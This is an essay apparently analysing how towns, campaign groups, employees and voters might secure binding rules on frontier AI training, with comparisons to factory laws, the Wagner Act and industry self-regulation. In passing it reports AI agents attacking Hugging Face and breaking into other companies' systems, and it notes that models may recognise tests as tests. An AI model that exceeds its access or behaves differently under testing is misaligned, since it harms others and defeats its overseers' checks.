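Local communities have already used this kind of power. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). But Rosebud Consulting, cited in Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), counted 44 successful restrictions.

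Most of the measures rely on towns' authority over land use. The Ohio examples below come from WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), and the Kansas example comes from The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

| Place | What the measure does | Vote in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Trenton, Ohio | Bans data centres above 25 megawatts | 80% |
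| Urbana, Ohio | Bans data centres above 7.5 megawatts | 77% |
| Grove City, Ohio | Requires a citywide vote on projects of 50 acres or more, above 20 megawatts, or using over 500,000 gallons of water a day | 54.6% |
| Perry, Ohio | Makes developers post a bond to back promises of jobs and tax revenue before they get incentives | 87% |
| A community in Kansas | Bans centres using over 100,000 gallons of water a day for ten years | Passed |

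These rules are binding because a town can refuse a building permit. Some are hard for a council to repeal because voters wrote them into the city's charter. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, went further and recalled three commissioners who had approved a Meta data centre a year earlier, WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reported. Local politicians elsewhere therefore have reason to think carefully before approving another one.

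None of the measures is a compute rule or an evaluation rule, however. A 25-megawatt cap limits the power a building can draw. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, including cooling, it allows about 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the building manages 10¹⁹ operations per second, and

10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

So a developer could obey the cap and still reach California's threshold after about four months of training. Reaching the 10²⁷ operations of a current frontier model would take just over three years, but a developer could shorten that by linking several sites or using newer chips, which do more work per watt. The cap also blocks a large data centre that streams films and trains no models.

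Scarcer compute doesn't by itself make training safer either. A developer that can't get enough chips decides whether to cut back on training, serving customers or safety testing. If it's afraid of falling behind, it might well cut the testing first.

### Whether the building simply moves

WVXU reports that projects that already have permits will largely go ahead. Analysts quoted in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* think developers may take the rest to other states, and many of them point out that slower building in the US needn't reduce demand for AI computing.

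Suppose, using invented figures, that the towns that voted for limits would have hosted 5% of the country's planned capacity, and that companies rebuild four-fifths of that elsewhere. National capacity then falls by only 1%, plus whatever the companies lose through delay. As more places adopt limits, fewer sites remain, so the proportion that moves should fall and each new limit should reduce capacity more than the last. A statewide limit would have a larger effect. The campaign group Conserve Ohio wants to put a constitutional amendment on the 2027 ballot that would prohibit data centres above 25 megawatts. Texas matters even more because it accounts for about a quarter of the US capacity due to open by 2030, and its incoming governor has promised a moratorium.

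Companies could also build data centres abroad. Trump threatened after the election to penalise American companies that do, which would remove that option, though presumably he hopes they'll build in America instead. For anyone who wants binding rules, data centres in Ohio are much better than data centres in a country that won't regulate them, so a successful local campaign could make federal enforcement harder if it drives the chips overseas.

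According to the National Law Review, the limits have the side effect of making data centres that already have approvals and power more valuable, since they face less new competition. Frontier developers that secured their sites early may gain an advantage over newcomers.

Communities are good at acting together, which is often the hardest thing for unorganised people. Citizens rather than officials began more than half the data center ballot measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). In Ohio, a coalition that included lawyers helped more than a dozen communities draft their ballot language. The group Data Center Resistance claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Even if that ratio is exaggerated, the industry lost despite its spending when people voted on a specific building.

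Perry's bond suggests how a village could use its leverage to ask for safety. In return for a tax break, it could ask the developer to promise that an independent evaluator will examine any model trained on the site. But the village has no staff who could tell whether the developer kept the promise, and the developer could accept an offer from a neighbouring village that asked only for jobs. It also isn't clear that residents want such a promise. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, told reporters she doesn't oppose AI in general.

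### PauseAI and Irreplaceable

Some campaign groups do want to limit training itself. PauseAI wants an international halt to the development of the most powerful models. In *The Feasibility of a Pause*, it argues that governments could enforce a halt because a few companies control the supply of advanced chips. It also argues that governments would agree to one, because politicians fear losing support and, once they recognise the danger, would see uncontrolled AI abroad as a threat to national security. PauseAI adds that countries have agreed to ban dangerous things before, and that protests outside AI companies add pressure by hurting their reputation with customers, investors and recruits.

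The argument about chips is strong, but it concerns what states could do if they tried, and so does the evidence from treaties. The Montreal Protocol, which helped to cut emissions of ozone-depleting substances by more than 99%, shows that nearly every state can comply with a ban, but not that protesters can get states to adopt one. Some of PauseAI's other examples are poor models for a binding rule. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. The United Nations declaration on human cloning isn't legally binding, and no company stood to make trillions of dollars from cloning people.

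Two of PauseAI's premises have also become less plausible. It suggests that a ban in the United States, or even just in California, would be enough for a time because China is far behind, but on at least one index that gap has since almost closed. It claims that few companies would lobby against a pause, but the industry's large donations to Leading the Future suggest otherwise.

PauseAI is more persuasive on preparation. It expects accidents and unemployment to change people's minds, perhaps suddenly, and wants to have proposals ready for politicians when that happens. The campaign must still exist and have a usable draft when the crisis comes, but it doesn't have to create the crisis or even most of the public's concern. The three groups that sponsored SB 53 showed that campaigners can get a draft enacted, although theirs was much less demanding than a pause.

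Irreplaceable, a newer group, is relying on Congress. In December 2026 it launched a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development, AP reported. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, expects growing numbers of Americans to call on their representatives until the opposition to regulation "breaks". He says a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws. This seems circular, since Congress would have to enact the pause first, but a frightened Congress might manage that because a short moratorium is much quicker to draft than an evaluation regime.

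The campaign is modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which called on the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The movement had wide public support, but neither country adopted the freeze. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and in November voters in eight of the nine states with a freeze measure on the ballot approved it. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected it.

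The movement may have succeeded indirectly. President Reagan, who had opposed it, signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit, while others give more to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. Irreplaceable can reasonably hope for a similar effect, in which it demands a halt and a government settles for mandatory testing. But the freeze is a discouraging precedent for getting the halt itself.

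### The employees' letter

In July 2026 employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,100 people had signed at its launch. The signatories complain about competitive pressure, which suggests they would accept a limit if it applied to all the companies at once.

OpenAI's August pause, Amodei's September essay (whose title closely resembled the letter's) and the White House accord all followed the employees' letter by the end of September. The letter may not have caused them, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month, which would have given the companies a reason to act anyway. But the letter may have helped executives say what many of their staff already thought. No binding rule had followed by early December.

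Some employees have gone further than signing. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was "acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, stayed. He said publicly that the risk from present models is low, but put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that no single company or country can solve the problem alone. Resignations get attention, but they remove the people most willing to resist from the company, and if enough of them leave, the remaining staff will be less likely to object.

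### What employees can withhold

Ghazavi's advice to look at individuals inside organisations fits frontier developers well, because few people can do the developers' work and rivals compete for them. OpenAI's staff showed their power in November 2023, when their threat to leave helped bring Altman back.

But conditions then were unusually favourable. Microsoft had promised the employees jobs, and Altman's dismissal endangered a pending sale of their shares, so solidarity, career and money all gave them reason to demand his return. These motives would conflict in a campaign for slower training. An employee with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 if a strict rule cut the company's value by 10%, and no rival is offering to hire people so that they can slow down.

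Shares can also make an employee more independent. Someone who has sold enough can afford to resign, speak out or fund a campaign, and Anthropic's listing should make selling easier. Employees whose shares have not yet vested (become theirs to keep) are in a weaker position. Coxon left before his had vested, according to a September 2026 NDTV report. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel even the vested shares of people who wouldn't promise never to criticise it. OpenAI said it had never done so, and dropped the terms after journalists exposed them. Most American employees can also be dismissed without a reason, which deters organising.

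When employees do win, they tend to win a company policy, and they can't easily stop the company from withdrawing it later. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI weapons. It deleted the commitment on weapons in February 2025.

The companies are also relying less on human labour. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for those ratings, and people still supervise the work. OpenAI claimed in September to have built an "automated research intern", but Help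 Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

If a fifth of the researchers walked out and nobody replaced them, a company where people led 74% of the work would lose about 15% of its output (0.2 × 0.74). Once people led only 20% of the work, it would lose 4%. This calculation may understate employees' power for now, since a few people who each direct much of the AI work are hard to replace. Their leverage still seems likely to shrink, so those who want to use it have a reason to do so soon.

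### Inside knowledge

Employees may be more useful in enforcing a rule than in getting one enacted. A regulator often can't tell what a data centre is doing, but the people who run it can. Suppose 50 employees know about an illegal training run, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

If automation means that only five people know, the chance falls to about 10%. The 2% figure is invented, and colleagues who fear the same boss don't decide independently, but a secret is easier to keep when fewer people share it. Partly for this reason, a law could require a minimum number of staff to review and sign off on each large run.

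The 2% also depends on the law. SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a hidden run may not qualify. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has now won a seat in Congress, wants federal protection for AI whistleblowers. Crowell & Moring also describes a bill planned by Representative Ro Khanna that would impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. Those penalties could help employees, because an engineer whose manager tells her to switch off a safeguard could answer that she would be committing a crime.

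### Joining willing groups to an able state

Of these groups, only voters in places with a ballot initiative can enact a binding rule on training without persuading a legislature. Towns can enact and enforce rules on buildings, while employees and campaign groups can't enact rules at all. Except where towns enforce their own rules, all of these groups need a state to impose penalties. Employees, like embedded evaluators, can only make a breach more likely to be discovered.

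A coalition of campaigners, local groups and employees could divide the work. In California, for example, campaigners could draft an initiative requiring independent tests before a company uses a new frontier model internally and protecting employees who report breaches. Local groups that oppose data centres know how to collect signatures and win against richer opponents. Employees could advise on which tests a model can recognise as tests and which loopholes their own companies would use. If the measure passed, the Attorney General would enforce it in court, and the state would need evaluators, some of whom might be former employees of frontier developers.

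Such a coalition would be hard to hold together. Irreplaceable calls for a halt, the employees' letter was about pacing, and many residents mainly want a project to go somewhere else. Politicians can also satisfy the largest group without helping the others. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the cost of powering data centres. That is more than enough votes to override a veto, and no bill on frontier training has come close to that support. If electricity bills fall, campaigners for training rules may lose many of their new allies, so they have good reason to get candidates to commit to a specific rule while voters are still angry.

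## Comparison with labour reform

A coalition of voters, campaigners and employees that forces a law on a reluctant industry would resemble the labour movement. Someone who thinks outside actors must win binding rules can appeal to that history:

1. Employers would not volunteer for radical labour reform, so workers had to win it from them.
2. Frontier developers resemble employers.
3. So developers won't volunteer for binding rules, and outside actors must win the rules from them.

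Laurence's example of the corporate community supports the first premise. The second premise is weaker, because developers have to resemble employers in whatever made employers unwilling to accept reform. Even a sound version of the argument would show only that the job falls to outsiders, not that they can do it. Workers could stop production, and if outsiders have no comparable power, the analogy gives them little reason to hope they will succeed.

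### The Staffordshire potteries

Marx records in *Capital Volume One* that some employers did ask for a law. Twenty-six firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for "some legislative enactment" on child labour, saying that no agreement among manufacturers could end the evils they described. Marx dates the petition to early 1863, but the firms probably wrote it earlier, since it asked for an official inquiry and he found it in that inquiry's first report, published in 1863.

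Hansard's *Bill 55 second reading* is the official record of a parliamentary debate on a bill in June 1864. The minister, Henry Bruce, said the potteries employed about 4,500 children aged 8 to 12 and 6,500 young people aged 13 to 18. The children generally worked 11 or 12 hours a day under the best employers and sometimes 13 or 14 under the worst. The employers themselves had written that the work stunted children's growth and often led to consumption and deformed spines, but only some of them would have joined a voluntary scheme. Bruce thought their campaign was perhaps the first of its kind started by employers.

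These firms were conditionally willing, and Marx uses them to argue that competition forces employers to act as they do, whatever their good or ill will. He also describes cotton manufacturers in Blackburn who agreed to shorten working hours in their mills until late 1871. The wealthier firms used the drop in output to expand at the expense of the small ones, whose owners then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised them money for it. A frontier developer that lost ground under a voluntary slowdown might likewise fund campaigners for a law.

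The potters' petition is still only modest evidence of what employers will accept, because the owners wanted terms that were stricter than the government's on age but looser on schooling. The government's bill extended the Factory Acts to the potteries, so children could start at eight but work only half-time, and had to attend school. The owners wanted to ban work before the age of ten and then apply rules like those of the Mines Act of 1860. School inspectors had reported that that Act's education clauses achieved very little, and one called them "a complete failure" in Staffordshire and Shropshire. One ally in Parliament promised that the owners would try to make either law work, which counts in their favour.

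The owners also asked to join a system that other people had fought for. In Hansard's *Bill 55 committee*, the MP John Roebuck said manufacturers had opposed every reform of the previous 40 years. Bruce replied that the owners wanted a law because they had no other way to protect their workers' health. Both could be right, since the potters asked for regulation only after decades of factory law had shown that an industry could survive it. The petition didn't produce a law by itself. According to Hansard, Bruce told Parliament in July 1863 that the government had no plans for a bill.

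Many workmen petitioned against the Factory Act. They hired the boys themselves, and some idled early in the week, then needed the boys to work long days at the end of it. Roebuck warned that masters could control what their workmen signed, so the petitions may not show what the men thought. Even so, the potteries don't fit a simple story in which employers resist reform and workers demand it.

The pottery law doesn't refute the first premise if that premise is about *radical* reform. The law raised costs for every firm and left the owners in charge of their factories. A law that gave workers power inside the firm would be a harder test.

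### The National Labor Relations Act of 1935

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935, also called the Wagner Act, protected the right of most American private-sector workers to form unions and required employers to bargain with them. It also set up a board that could order a company to reinstate workers it had dismissed for organising. Some prominent employers supported Social Security that year, but business overwhelmingly opposed the Wagner Act.

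Scholars disagree about who deserves credit for the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. Nearly 1.5 million American workers went on strike in 1934, and strikes led by radicals shut down much of Minneapolis and San Francisco. Goldfield (1989), in *Worker Insurgency, Radical Organization, and New Deal Labor Legislation*, argues that this unrest and the radical organisations behind it influenced both the Act's passage and its final form. He rejects theories in which the state acts independently of pressure from society.

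Theda Skocpol and Kenneth Finegold answered Goldfield in *Explaining New Deal Labor Policy* (Skocpol, Finegold and Goldfield 1990). They think the Wagner Act passed mainly because liberal Democrats gained strength in Congress in the 1934 election and because the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, Roosevelt's earlier attempt to organise industry, failed to revive the economy. Goldfield replied that the protests had influenced the election, and that the Wagner Act was already certain to pass when the Supreme Court struck down the 1933 law.

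The dates support part of Goldfield's reply, since the Senate passed the Wagner Act on 16 May 1935 and the Court did not rule until 27 May. But Skocpol and Finegold's point is about the earlier law's economic failure, which was visible well before the ruling. Goldfield's point about the election is stronger. If strikes helped to elect the liberals who passed the Act, the strikers got their way partly through party politics. How much the strikes contributed is hard to measure, because the Depression was also turning voters against the Republicans.

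*Labor and the Political Leadership of New Deal America* describes a less flattering interpretation, in which the Roosevelt government passed laws favourable to workers reluctantly and wanted to contain more radical demands. On that view, workers did win a law, but perhaps not the one the most militant of them wanted.

Neither side in the 1990 exchange credits employers, so the Wagner Act supports the first premise better than the potteries do. The dispute matters more for what outsiders should expect now. If Skocpol and Finegold are right, a change in Congress and the visible failure of an existing policy can produce a strong law, so the November 2026 election and the weakness of the voluntary accord look promising. But after the 1934 election Democrats held 322 of 435 House seats and 69 of 96 Senate seats, more than two-thirds of each chamber, and a Democratic president signed the Act.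 Their majorities in January 2027 will be well short of two-thirds, and the president opposes limits. If Goldfield is right, the prospects are even worse, because nothing like the strikes of 1934 has happened over frontier training.

Enforcing the Wagner Act took another struggle. Many companies ignored it until the Supreme Court upheld it in April 1937, shortly after workers had occupied General Motors plants and forced the company to recognise their union. Temin argues in *Changes in Labor Relations during the New Deal and War* that labour relations took a decade and a half from 1933 to settle, through many laws, court decisions and administrative acts. The strikers of 1937 helped make an existing law effective, which voters can't easily do between elections.

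The two episodes suggest that employers accept a shared cost more readily than a loss of control, and frontier developers may be similar. Anthropic has offered to accept testing and evaluators, but its October draft bill tightly limited the government's power to block a model. A duty to test resembles the pottery law, while a regulator's power to stop a training run is closer to the Wagner Act, so the labour analogy predicts that developers will resist that power more than a duty to test.

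### Distance, profit and belief

Laurence's three reasons for employers' unwillingness were distance from the harm, profit and ideology.

Distance is the weakest of these when applied to developers. Laurence points out that affluent executives rarely have close relationships with low-wage workers and meet them mostly as subordinates, so they have no vivid sense of what those workers suffer. By contrast, a large enough AI catastrophe would harm developers' executives too. Developers also know more about the danger than the public does, whereas low-wage workers know more about their own working conditions than their employers do.

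Sharing a risk doesn't make someone weigh it properly, though. Suppose an executive would gain $200 million by racing, values his own survival at $5 billion, and thinks racing adds one percentage point to the chance that everyone dies. If he thinks only of himself, the extra risk costs him $50 million, so he races. Self-interest would restrain him only if he thought racing added more than four percentage points, yet even one point amounts to 80 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. In smaller disasters, the people who make the decisions are again separated from the people harmed. When an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, the developer's executives are no more likely than anyone else to be among the victims.

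Profit gives AI developers a reason to resist binding rules, as it gave employers a reason to resist labour reform, and the sums are far larger than in Staffordshire. But the Staffordshire potters profited from cheap child labour and still asked for a limit on it, because much of what each firm feared was losing business to rivals. Developers' profits also depend partly on their position relative to rivals, which a rule that slows all of them equally would preserve. Radical labour reform, by contrast, moves money and power from employers to workers even when it covers every firm. Profit is therefore a weaker reason for a developer to resist an equal limit than for an employer to resist radical labour reform. It remains a strong reason to resist a rule that would shrink the whole industry or remove the leading company's advantage.

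Ideology needs the most adaptation when the comparison moves from labour to AI. Laurence borrows the philosopher Tommie Shelby's account of ideology as a system of belief that sustains an injustice by distorting people's understanding of society. Executives who attribute their own success to merit and workers' poverty to personal failings find it easy to dismiss complaints. Several leaders of frontier AI developers talk constantly about the danger, so developers can't all be said to dismiss it. The comparable belief in their case is that one's own company is the safest, so the world is better off if it stays in front. Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends partly on this belief.

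A developer may believe that it is the careful company that should build advanced AI first. This may be true of one company, but if five developers each believe it, at least four are wrong. An employer who learns how badly his workers live has some reason to change his mind about the system, whereas a developer who learns that AI is more dangerous than expected may conclude that it is even more important for the careful company to build it first. A developer with this belief can support a law that makes rivals more careful, but it has much less reason to support one that lets a regulator stop its own work, because it will expect the regulator to be making a mistake.

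Laurence also predicts that labour reform will unite business, with firms the reform doesn't affect joining the opposition. AI regulation hasn't united business in this way. Anthropic and Meta, for example, have funded opposite sides in elections. A divided industry is easier to legislate against, and outsiders can look for allies within it, as the Blackburn workers could among the small employers.

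### What workers had that the public lacks

Laurence thinks low-wage workers are better candidates than employers to bring about labour reform because they experience the injustice, know others who do, and would gain from ending it. The public is a weaker candidate in all three respects when it comes to frontier training, because most people face a risk of harm but have not yet been harmed.

Present harm also leaves evidence. In 1864 Bruce told Parliament that among men aged 45 to 55 in Stoke-upon-Trent, 1,309 per 100,000 died of chest disease, against 322 in healthy districts of Northumberland. Members still argued about the size of the harm, though everyone could see it. A doctor had claimed that two-thirds of potters had scrofula, a tuberculous disease of the glands, but he had drawn mostly on patients at his infirmary and later reduced the figure to about a third. Nobody can compare a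 country that has lost control of its AI with one that hasn't, so legislators considering AI rules have to rely on tests, smaller incidents and argument.

Workers could also withhold their labour, which employers needed every day. Most people exposed to AI risk supply developers with nothing comparable. They can cancel their subscriptions, but if a million customers paying $20 a month did so, a company with annual revenue of $60 billion would lose 0.4% of it. Developers' own staff and the towns where developers want to build have more leverage, but both groups are small compared with the public, and neither was formed to represent it.

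Voting partly makes up for this, but only for people who can vote where the developers are. About 96% of people live outside the United States. A farmer in Kenya is exposed to the same catastrophe as a voter in Ohio but has no vote in American elections. Laurence argues that people who suffer an injustice often have a special authority over how to resist it. For instance, only a firm's workers may decide to risk their jobs in a strike. No group can claim that authority for everyone exposed to frontier training, so an American campaign has to act for many people it has not consulted.

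Yet the children in the potteries had no votes either, and very little power to strike. Most of their fathers couldn't vote until 1867 at the earliest. The children got a law because doctors, inspectors, ministers and some of the owners acted for them. That makes the potteries a closer parallel to frontier training than the strikes of the 1930s, and it suggests that the public's lack of leverage needn't prevent binding rules. It also means the result depends more heavily on people inside government and industry, whom the argument by analogy treats as the opposition.

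### How long Parliament had to correct its mistakes

The comparison with labour reform holds best in enforcement. The Factory Act of 1847 limited 13- to 18-year-olds and women to ten hours' work a day from May 1848. Some mill-owners responded by moving workers in and out in relays over a day of up to 15 hours, so that inspectors couldn't tell how long anyone had worked. Leonard Horner, the inspector for Lancashire, brought ten prosecutions, and the magistrates supported him in only one.

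Many magistrates owned mills. Marx describes a cotton-spinner called Eskrigge, who asked an inspector to approve a relay scheme and was refused. A few months later, as a magistrate in Stockport, Eskrigge acquitted another owner charged with using the same scheme, then introduced it in his own mill. Marx was hostile to the mill owners, but he relies heavily on the inspectors' published reports. A developer that chooses its own evaluator has a similar but less blatant advantage.

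In February 1850 a senior court decided in the owners' favour, and in August Parliament passed a new Act that slightly lengthened the working day but required women and young people to do all their work between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. Inspectors no longer had to add up each worker's hours, because finding a woman at her machine at seven in the evening was enough to prove a breach. The same choice arises with Anthropic's 14-day wait, which lets safety research go ahead. A ban on all internal use during the wait would be cruder and would delay some useful work, but an evaluator could check it much more easily.

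Parliament took 27 months to close the gap. At the eight-month halving rate that Carlsmith cites, the compute needed for a given capability falls to about a tenth in that time. A loophole in a compute rule that lasted as long could therefore let through models that the legislature never had in mind.

Factory law as a whole developed far more slowly. Parliament passed its first Act in 1802 and an effective one, with four inspectors, in 1833. According to UK Parliament's history, further Acts were needed even after 1847 to remove ambiguities that owners were exploiting. *A History Of Factory Legislation* describes successive generations of officials applying the principle in "tentative instalments". Each delay meant injuries to children that earlier action could have prevented, but Parliament could always pass a better law later.

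A loss of control over AI might not allow that. Suppose a weak rule leaves a 2% chance each year of a disaster that nobody can reverse. Over 17 years, the time from the 1833 Act to the 1850 one, the chance of at least one such disaster is

1 − 0.98¹⁷ ≈ 29%

The 2% figure is invented, and many mistakes in an AI law would be as correctable as those in the Factory Acts. If a reporting deadline is too long, for example, a legislature can shorten it. The danger is in starting with rules that can't stop a training run and planning to strengthen them after they fail. It would be safer to start by giving a regulator the power to stop a run, then relax that power if it proved unnecessary, although the industry would fight this approach hardest.

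Employers also changed their minds over time. Hansard records Lord Shaftesbury, the leading campaigner for factory reform, quoting an inspector's figures to show that the Acts had not ruined the textile trade. Cotton exports rose 78%, from £18.8 million in 1844 to £33.4 million in 1858. Free trade and new machinery probably explain much of that increase, but the ruin that manufacturers had predicted didn't come. Several former opponents in Parliament said that seeing the Acts work had changed their minds. Developers who oppose binding rules may likewise come to accept them, but only after a law has been in force for years, which is too late to help pass the first one.

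## Comparison with corporate reform in other industries

Companies in other industries have sometimes accepted binding safety rules within a few years of a disaster or a scare, far faster than Parliament bound the mill-owners. They have also adopted non-binding codes. Comparing these cases gives some idea of what frontier developers would need before they accepted a rule they couldn't drop.

### Responsible Care

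In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with a code called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. The code listed over 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the code, but hadn't expelled anyone by the late 1990s.

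*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether a code like this works. Many economists expected such a code to fail, because a careless company could join for the reputation and skip the effort. Other scholars thought that embarrassment in front of peers, new norms and shared know-how would improve members' behaviour even without penalties.

King and Lenox used the reports on toxic emissions that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members. Since a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, they gave each of 246 chemicals a weight:

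weight = 1 ÷ (pounds spilled before a company must report it)

The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit in a year, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. This let them compare a large pesticide plant with a small paint factory.

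Firms that polluted more than others of their type were more likely to be members, and so were large and well-known firms. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant, so they are cautious about saying that the code made members worse, but more confident that it didn't make them better. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but the non-members were the ones that sped up their cuts after 1990.

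Members may have looked worse partly because they reported their emissions more honestly. A later paper, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), studied 3,278 plants, corrected for the kind of firm that chooses to join, and also found that membership made pollution worse. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same economists, found that membership reduced accidents.

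One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, a voluntary code for frontier developers should work better against dangers to the developer, such as the theft of its model's weights, than against harm the model does to strangers.

### The nuclear operators' institute

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 caused no known deaths, but it put the future of every American nuclear plant in doubt. By the end of the year, the companies that ran the plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO inspects each member using teams that include experienced staff from other plants.

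The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute and judged it a surprising success. The title of his 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the operators' position after the accident. A well-run company could lose its business because of a mistake at a badly run one, so it had reason to care how the others behaved. INPO made use of this shared interest. Every year, in a closed session, it shows the chief executives a ranking of their plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

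The operators also shared a financial risk. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, requires them all to contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. In *Why is INPO far more effective*, a blog post scathing about the official regulator, Devanney argues that this made the plants one another's insurers. He adds that INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but that a plant that refused to join would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

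INPO's peer review had much more force because everyone knew that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could close a plant. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that senior management was to blame, and the company's chairman and president both left early the next year.

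Rees's evidence is less systematic than King and Lenox's. Every American operator joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years. The operators also had less to lose by cooperating than most companies do. Many were regulated monopolies that didn't compete for customers, and a plant with fewer breakdowns sells more electricity.

### The Bangladesh Accord

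In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,138 people, many of whom had been making clothes for Western brands. Within weeks, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. The brands committed to inspections, repairs and training at the factories that supplied them (Thomas, Hlavkova and El-Hosseny, *Bangladesh Accord arbitrations signal new beginnings*).

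The unions had tried to get a similar agreement before the disaster. According to Clean Clothes Campaign, Gap helped negotiate and draft the text in 2011 but announced in October 2012 that it would keep its own monitoring instead. Only two companies had signed by the time Rana Plaza collapsed, too few for the agreement to take effect. More than 200 eventually signed the Accord. The disaster made more brands willing to sign, and they could do so quickly because a draft already existed.

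The Accord was a contract with the unions as parties, so they could enforce it, and a brand couldn't free itself by publishing a new policy. *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights, Part II* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2013) quotes the procedure for disputes. A seven-member steering committee would decide by majority vote within 21 days. Either side could then appeal to arbitrators, and a court in the company's home country could enforce their decision.

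Unions used the Bangladesh Accord's binding arbitration process against two brands. A tribunal in The Hague unanimously let the complaints go ahead (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Bangladesh Accord's binding arbitration process scores legal win*). One brand settled in 2018 for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs.

Even so, the Accord bound only companies that chose to sign, and only for five years. Later versions have kept the legal enforcement, but companies have had to sign each one anew. Gap and Walmart helped set up a rival scheme that gave unions no comparable right to take them to arbitration. A company could therefore respond publicly to the disaster while avoiding the stricter contract, much as a developer can now point to the White House Accord.

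The brands also had an easier decision than frontier developers would. They accepted inspections of factories owned by other people, who bore much of the cost and disruption. A developer that signed a similar contract would let outsiders interfere with its own most valuable work.

### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, but it resisted regulation for the next decade.

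In September 1986 DuPont changed its position, saying publicly that it would now be "prudent to limit worldwide emissions" and supporting an international agreement. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998. In March 1988, within a week of new evidence of ozone loss over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

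*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) attributes the change largely to profit and the threat of regulation. An American ban on most CFC aerosols in the 1970s had left the industry with too many factories and very low margins. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 then made strict American rules look inevitable. DuPont preferred an international agreement that would bind its European rivals too. It also expected to be good at making the substitutes, which would sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. It planned to replace up to 40% of future CFC demand with one family of substitutes. At five times the price, 40% of the volume would bring in twice the revenue (0.4 × 5 = 2), though the substitutes also cost more to make.

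DuPont had found candidate substitutes for CFCs in the 1970s but stopped developing them around 1981, because nobody would pay more for them while CFCs remained legal. Some writers claim that the ozone treaty was easy because substitutes were ready, but Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the negotiations, calls this "simply wrong" in a comment quoted in *Lost in Ozone Again* (2011).

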